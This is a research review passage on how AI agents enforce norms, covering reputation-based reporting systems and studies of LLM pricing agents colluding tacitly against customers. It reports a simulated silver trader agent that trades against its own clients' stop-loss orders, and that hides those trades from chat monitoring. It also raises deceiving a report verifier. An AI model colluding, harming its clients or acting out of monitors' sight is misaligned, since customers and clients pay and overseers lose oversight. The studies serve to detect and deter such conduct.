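Backfire's main weakness is that compliant agents and the verifier both make mistakes. Under EscRepVote, a false report reduces an agent's influence but never removes it, so an honest mistake does less harm. When agents on social media were prompted to win at all costs, the two mechanisms removed about the same share of violators by the end, but Backfire removed roughly twice as many compliant agents.

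Ye and Steinhardt recommend EscRepVote to designers who do not know what kind of bad agents to expect. This is reasonable advice for avoiding the worst outcomes, but Backfire has a higher average across the 12 settings (3.0 against 2.8). A designer who expects heavy abuse of the reporting system might sensibly choose Backfire.

Small differences between scores in the table mean little. EscRepVote scored 2.76 in the first setting over eight repeats, but 3.40 in a separate test of the penalty factor that used four. That test compared penalty factors of 1, 3, 5 and 7 in nine settings. A factor of 3 did best in six settings and a factor of 1 in none, though the two differed by only 0.06 in one setting.

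The score also does not measure how many violators remain. A mechanism that removed 10 per cent of violators and 2 per cent of compliant agents would score 5, while one that removed 90 per cent and 30 per cent would score 3. Many designers would prefer the second, particularly if a single remaining violator could do serious damage.

Reputation was partly meant to save money by reducing the verifier's work. In eight settings, EscRepVote used less of the verifier's time than Checked did, but it used 71 per cent more in the social media environment with agents told to abuse reports.

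### Removing agents without deterring them

The platform showed the agents which of them had been removed, but not who had reported whom, which reports the verifier had accepted, or anyone's reputation. An agent whose reputation had fallen to 0.02 could not tell that the platform was now ignoring its reports.

These mechanisms therefore worked by filtering out unreliable reports and removing violators, not by teaching agents that false reports are a bad idea. Punished agents in Axelrod's simulation learned nothing either. Showing agents their reputations might add some deterrence, but it might also help a dishonest agent work out how many false reports it could get away with.

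Keeping the penalty for rejected reports secret may have improved Backfire's results in particular. If agents had known that one rejected report would remove them, the cautious ones might have stopped reporting altogether, even when they had seen a real violation. The experiments did not test this, because the prompt mentioned only that a report might get its target banned.

### A partly formal system

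Four of the five mechanisms rely on a central verifier. The fifth acted on the agents' reports alone and was the easiest to abuse. In all five, the platform carries out the removal. The agents provide the evidence but do not decide what counts as a violation or what the consequence should be, so the system is partly formal, closer to neighbours calling the police than to neighbours shunning one another.

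The reporting system is only as reliable as its verifier. The experiments used a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, because checking every report with a large one would be expensive. They did not test whether an attacker could deceive the verifier. One obvious way to try would be to put a misleading argument in the stated reason for a report, which the verifier reads.

EscRepVote could also become too harsh over time. If the verifier rejects 5 per cent of an honest agent's reports, the agent's reputation falls to 0.68 after 100 reports and 0.20 after 1,000, and it keeps falling towards zero. This hardly matters over 15 rounds, but on a platform that ran for years, the most active honest reporters would end up with almost no influence unless old mistakes eventually expired.

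New accounts create the opposite problem, because every newcomer starts with a reputation of 2/3 and anyone who can keep opening accounts can escape a bad record. This could not happen in the experiments, which used a fixed population. On Moltbook, Zhang and colleagues found signs of coordination, such as similar names or duplicate posts, in 13.7 per cent of agents. Zerhoudi and colleagues, by contrast, found that almost every linked owner account on X controlled only one agent. Either way, a platform would need some way to check who is behind an account before it could rely on reputations.

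Voluntary reporting also misses violations that no agent chooses to report. Ye and Steinhardt suggest occasionally requiring each agent to review another agent chosen at random, which would also make it harder for agents to single out rivals.

Finally, EscRepVote punishes norm violations more harshly than false reports. False reporters lose a little influence at first and more later, something like the graduated sanctions that Ostrom described. But the system permanently removes an agent that breaks a norm the first time the verifier confirms a violation. Ye and Steinhardt propose trying milder penalties, such as temporary suspension or showing an agent's posts to fewer users. These would do less harm when the verifier was wrong, but would also give agents less reason to obey the norms.

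## When the norm harms outsiders: collusion among pricing and trading agents

Ye and Steinhardt's bad agents misused enforcement against members of their own group. Enforcement can also work as the members want and harm people outside the group. Suppose two shops keep their prices high, and whenever one offers a discount, the other starts a price war. In this prisoner's dilemma, the shops cooperate by keeping prices high, and their customers pay more. Economists call this collusion, or tacit collusion if the firms never discuss it.

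### One price cut and the price war that follows

Programs can learn tacit collusion by trial and error, as Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues found in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020). They gave each of two simulated firms a Q-learning program, a simple reinforcement learner that keeps a table of the expected profit from each of 15 possible prices, given both firms' prices in the previous period. The programs could not communicate and had no instructions to collude.

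Each unit costs 1 to make. A firm that charges *p* while its rival charges *r* sells to this share of potential customers:

e^(4(2 − *p*)) / (e^(4(2 − *p*)) + e^(4(2 − *r*)) + 1)

In the Nash equilibrium of a single period, both firms charge 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge 1.92. Calvano and colleagues measured collusion by the profit gain,

(actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit),

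which is 0 under competition and 100 per cent under perfect collusion. Across a wide range of learning settings, the average profit gain was between 70 and 90 per cent.

High prices alone don't prove collusion, since programs that learned badly might also overcharge. The researchers therefore forced one firm to cut its price for a single period and watched what happened. The table shows a case in which both firms had settled on a price of 1.78. The prices just after the cut are averages, and profits are calculated per 100 potential customers using the formula above.

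| Period | Firm A's price | Firm B's price | Firm A's profit | Firm B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cut | 1.78 | 1.78 | 32.3 | 32.3 |
| Forced cut by firm A | 1.58 | 1.78 | 35.5 | 21.4 |
| Next period | 1.55 | 1.54 | 24.9 | 25.5 |
| Usually 5 to 7 periods later | 1.78 | 1.78 | 32.3 | 32.3 |

Firm A gains 3.2 from the cut, earns 7.4 less than usual in the next period, and continues to earn less than usual until prices recover. Overall, a cut of this size lowered the firm's long-run profit by about 3 per cent and was unprofitable in 96 per cent of cases. Firm A's program also lowers its price a little further in the period after the cut, before firm B has responded. Calvano and colleagues take this as a sign that the program had learned to expect the punishment.

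High prices sustained this way nearly pass all three of Anagnou and Salge's tests for a norm. Each pair of programs settled into a stable pattern, and different pairs settled on different prices. When the researchers gave trained programs new partners, the profit gain fell from 85 per cent to about 20 per cent before the new pairs found high prices of their own. Programs with no memory, which cannot punish a price cut, earned only slightly more than the coarse list of prices alone would produce, so collusion depended on the sanction.

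This sanction also avoids second-order free-riding, because punishing immediately raises firm B's profit. When firm A charges 1.55, firm B earns 25.5 by charging 1.54 and would earn 19.9 by staying at 1.78. Larger groups also colluded, but less fully, with a profit gain of 64 per cent among three firms and 56 per cent among four. The punishment benefits the outsiders, who are the customers, because they pay less during a price war.

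The main practical limit was time, since the programs usually needed hundreds of thousands of periods to settle down.

### A sentence about profit or a sentence about sales

Language models don't have this limit. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put two copies of GPT-4 in the same kind of market for 300 periods. Each agent saw past prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. Each was prompted to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

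The researchers compared two endings to the opening instructions. One was an instruction not to "take actions which undermine profitability", and the other was a reminder that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Prices rose above the competitive level with both. They averaged 1.69 with the reminder about sales and were clearly higher with the instruction about profitability, which led to profits close to a monopolist's. The reminder gave the agents no new information, because agents without it answered correctly when asked about the effect of undercutting a competitor. It seems to have changed what they focused on.

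A third version of the prompt added a statement that profit now is better than profit later. This should weaken collusion, since an agent that cares less about the future is less deterred by the threat of a price war. Prices hardly changed, and the agents mentioned price wars in their notes more often than they did without the statement. Fish and colleagues suggest that mentioning the future at all may have made the agents think about it more.

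To test whether fear of a price war kept prices up, the researchers returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent's next price rose by an average of 0.039, about 5 per cent of a monopolist's markup over cost. Replacing the notes with a sentence about undercutting lowered the price by 0.038. The agents' notes therefore affected their prices, although each change was small.

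The evidence that the agents punished one another is weaker. With the sentence about profitability, a rival's price cut of 10 cents was followed by a cut of about 1 cent in the next period, compared with only about 0.2 cents with the sentence about sales. Both responses were far weaker than those of Calvano's programs. The agents may have kept prices high largely because they expected to be punished, though the punishment would have been mild.

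The result also holds for a newer model. When Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, using the sentence about profitability, prices averaged 1.79.

### An invitation to push down the price of silver

Pricing agents in these markets had to discover collusion on their own. *A Push Down the Mountain* (Margolin, 2026) tests what happens when another trader proposes it. The simulation draws on a lawsuit over the London silver market, whose complaint quotes chats between traders at large banks. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, plays a silver trader at Deutsche Bank whose job is to serve clients, manage risk and maximise profit. Between 2007 and 2013 in the simulation, a trader at UBS sends it 58 messages, including six requests to help push the price.

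The potential victims are the agent's own clients, who have left stop-loss orders with the bank. These orders tell the bank to sell a client's silver automatically if the price falls to a set level, or to buy silver if it rises to one. A trader who pushes the price to that level triggers the orders at the clients' expense.

Margolin kept the requests the same and changed the sentences around them. For example, the first request was "Can you help me push silver down?" The loss version added that both banks would be "underwater" if the price stayed up. The blame version also included the line "you're the one I need to change that". The gain version included a promise that both banks would come out ahead, and the credit version added that the agent's weight would make it happen.

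The study measured what the agent said separately from what it did. Graders who could not see the framing judged whether the agent's chat messages agreed to UBS's proposals. For the six requests to push the price, the program recorded whether the agent traded in the direction UBS wanted and how much its clients lost when their orders were triggered.

| Framing of UBS's messages | Agreed in chat, on days without trading | Traded as UBS wanted | Clients' losses over ten runs |
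|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 20% | 5% | $0.76 million |
| Loss | 80% | 25% | $1.77 million |
| Gain | 13% | 10% | $1.21 million |
| Blame | 69% | 33% | $2.81 million |
| Credit | 28% | 18% | $1.27 million |

Agreement in chat poorly predicted whether agents traded. Across the six requests, agents under the loss framing agreed without trading 18 times. Agents under the blame framing traded 20 times and never agreed in the same message, so someone monitoring only the chat would have missed all 20 trades.

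Similar framing in a memo from the agent's own management had no clear effect on collusion. Chat agreement was 9 per cent with a neutral memo and between 14 and 20 per cent with the framed memos. But the framed memos made the agent trade 10 to 19 times as much before the first chat of the day. They also changed the content as well as the wording, reporting large profits or losses and raising the prospect of expansion or closure. With five runs per memo, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect on collusion.

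The main experiment is small too, with ten runs for each framing. Most of the trades UBS wanted came at the first two requests. A second model, Ministral 3 14B, showed no framing effect in five runs per version. It traded as UBS wanted 27 per cent of the time under neutral wording and between 13 and 33 per cent under the others. As in the two-player games, a frame that affects one model may not affect another.

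UBS's messages were scripted, so UBS could not punish a refusal. The study therefore tests framing and social expectations without enforcement. Adding a second bank that endorsed each request raised the share of trades UBS wanted from 18 to 40 per cent under the credit framing, but had no clear effect under the other framings.

### What Margolin found inside the model

Margolin returned to saved points in the runs and asked the model whether UBS's request was market manipulation. The probability of "yes" was 27 per cent when the latest message was neutral and between 12 and 15 per cent when it was framed, but this answer did not predict whether the agent had traded as UBS wanted. The agent's unprompted reasoning was more informative. There, it mentioned the misconduct in 21 per cent of the cases where it declined and in none of the 55 where it went along.

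Framing the earlier conversation had more effect than framing the latest request. After a neutral conversation, framing only the latest request raised the probability of a trade in UBS's direction from 18 per cent to between 25 and 30 per cent. After a framed conversation, the probability averaged 41 per cent even when the latest request was neutral.

Margolin also changed the model's internal activity directly. Margolin recorded how the model's activations (the numbers it computes as it processes text) differed between a neutral text and emotional texts about loss, gain, blame or credit. Adding this difference to the activations at a single decision made the agent sell through a client's stop-loss order in 37 of 40 replies, compared with 1 of 10 without it. All four emotions had this effect.

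Over whole runs, however, the loss and blame activations made the agent refuse all 60 requests and threaten to report UBS. Gain and credit activations raised trading in UBS's direction from 13 to 32 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The loss messages thus encouraged collusion, while the activations from loss texts discouraged it. Margolin found that the messages and the activations left almost unrelated patterns in the model, so the injected activations do not explain how UBS's framing worked. The agent's own past replies may explain part of the contrast, since it read each refusal before making its next decision. Each activation was tested in only five whole runs, and the single-decision test used one moment from one run.

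### A written ban or an enforced one

Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, compared two ways to prevent collusion. Two firms each decided how much to make of two products, with prices falling as total output rose. The study looked for market division, in which each firm mostly leaves one product to the other. Six pairings of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash played under three sets of rules, with 90 runs of each:

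- **No rule.** Agents simply tried to maximise profit.
- **Written ban.** The prompt prohibited collusion, market division and restricting output, and warned that decisions "may be monitored". Nothing happened to violators.
- **Enforced rules.** A program checked each round for signs such as specialisation. It could issue a warning, then fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, and finally a suspension. Agents saw their status every round and could regain good standing.

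The researchers scored each run from 0 (no evidence of collusion) to 4 (severe), based on how much more specialised the firms were and how much more concentrated the markets were than in the Nash equilibrium.

| | No rule | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The ban barely changed the average score. It seemed to help with two copies of Grok-4 Fast, whose score fell from 3.20 to 2.40, but the score for two copies of GPT-5 Mini rose from 2.93 to 3.60. The enforced rules lowered the score in all six pairings.

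Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain this with a simple condition. A penalty deters collusion if

chance of a penalty × size of the penalty ≥ extra profit from colluding.

If dividing the market earns a firm an extra 300 a round and carries a 40 per cent chance of a penalty, the penalty has to be at least 750 to offset the gain. A written ban with no penalty can't deter an agent that cares only about profit.

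The experiment doesn't show that fines alone made the difference. Agents under the enforced rules also got regular feedback, including advice to "diversify across commodities", and diversifying directly improves the score. A version with the same notices but no fines would separate the two effects. The threat of enforcement did not make most firms comply from the start, since the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

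Other studies disagree about both methods. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) found that a simple instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices down to between 1.03 and 1.05, close to the cost of production and well below the competitive level. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) found that telling a small DeepSeek model to avoid collusion raised its average price from 1.67 to 1.90 and reduced its profit. Fines from a "Warden" agent lowered the model's price only to 1.64, a change well within the variation between runs.

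Another weakness of a ban in the prompt is that the firm writing the prompt profits from collusion, so it has little reason to include a ban that works.

### Who has to be counted

From inside the group, a cartel and a well-run fishery look much the same. Members take less than they could, watch one another and respond when someone takes more. But restraint in a fishery leaves fish to breed, so there are more to catch later, while restraint in a cartel just leaves customers with fewer goods.

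Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid (2026), in *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems*, list distinguishing harmful collusion from beneficial cooperation as an open problem, and researchers make the distinction in different ways. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, describe collusion as generally secretive cooperation at other parties' expense. The harm to others matters more than the secrecy, since Calvano's programs set their prices openly. *Colosseum* (2026) compares a coalition's behaviour with the objective that the designer gave the whole system. This works for a team of agents with a shared task, but competing firms have no such objective. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026) lets an outside party, such as the platform's operator, decide which actions are harmful, but an operator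 that takes a commission on sales might not object to high prices.

Calvano's market is simple enough to count everybody. Customers' benefit is the difference between what a product is worth to them and what they pay. For this demand formula, when both firms charge *p*, the benefit per 100 potential customers is

25 × ln(1 + 2e^(4(2 − *p*))).

| Price | Both firms' profit | Customers' benefit | Total |
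|---|---|---|---|
| 1.47 (competitive) | 44.6 | 71.5 | 116.1 |
| 1.78 (typical collusion) | 64.6 | 44.0 | 108.6 |
| 1.92 (monopoly) | 67.5 | 32.7 | 100.2 |

Collusion at a price of 1.78 gives the firms 20.0 more and leaves their customers with 27.5 less. The norm therefore benefits the firms but does more harm than good overall, even if a pound matters as much to a firm as to a customer.

Penalties can take this loss into account. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) distinguishes fixed fines from damages that grow with the harm. If the two firms had to pay their customers' full loss of 27.5, collusion would stop being profitable once the chance of paying reached 73 per cent (20.0/27.5). With damages of three times the loss, a 24 per cent chance would be enough.

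Firms can divide a market without making customers worse off, so signs of collusion can mislead if nobody checks the effect on customers. *Institutional AI* builds on an earlier experiment in which firms often settled on making about 80 units of one product and 5 of the other. If the two firms specialise in opposite products, *Institutional AI*'s scoring system rates this as severe collusion. But in the earlier experiment's market, each product's price was 100 minus half that product's total output. With 85 units of each product, customers would pay 57.5, less than the Nash equilibrium price of 63.3, and the firms would earn almost the same profit as in that equilibrium.

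Outsiders can do little about a harmful norm. Customers don't set prices, so they cannot start a price war, and Margolin's clients could not see the chat. Calvano and colleagues suggest that competition authorities could demand firms' pricing programs and test them in a simulated copy of the market. An authority could then force one program to cut its price, as the researchers did, and see whether the other retaliates. Asking the program would be less useful. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT, it said it would not lead them to collude with other sellers.
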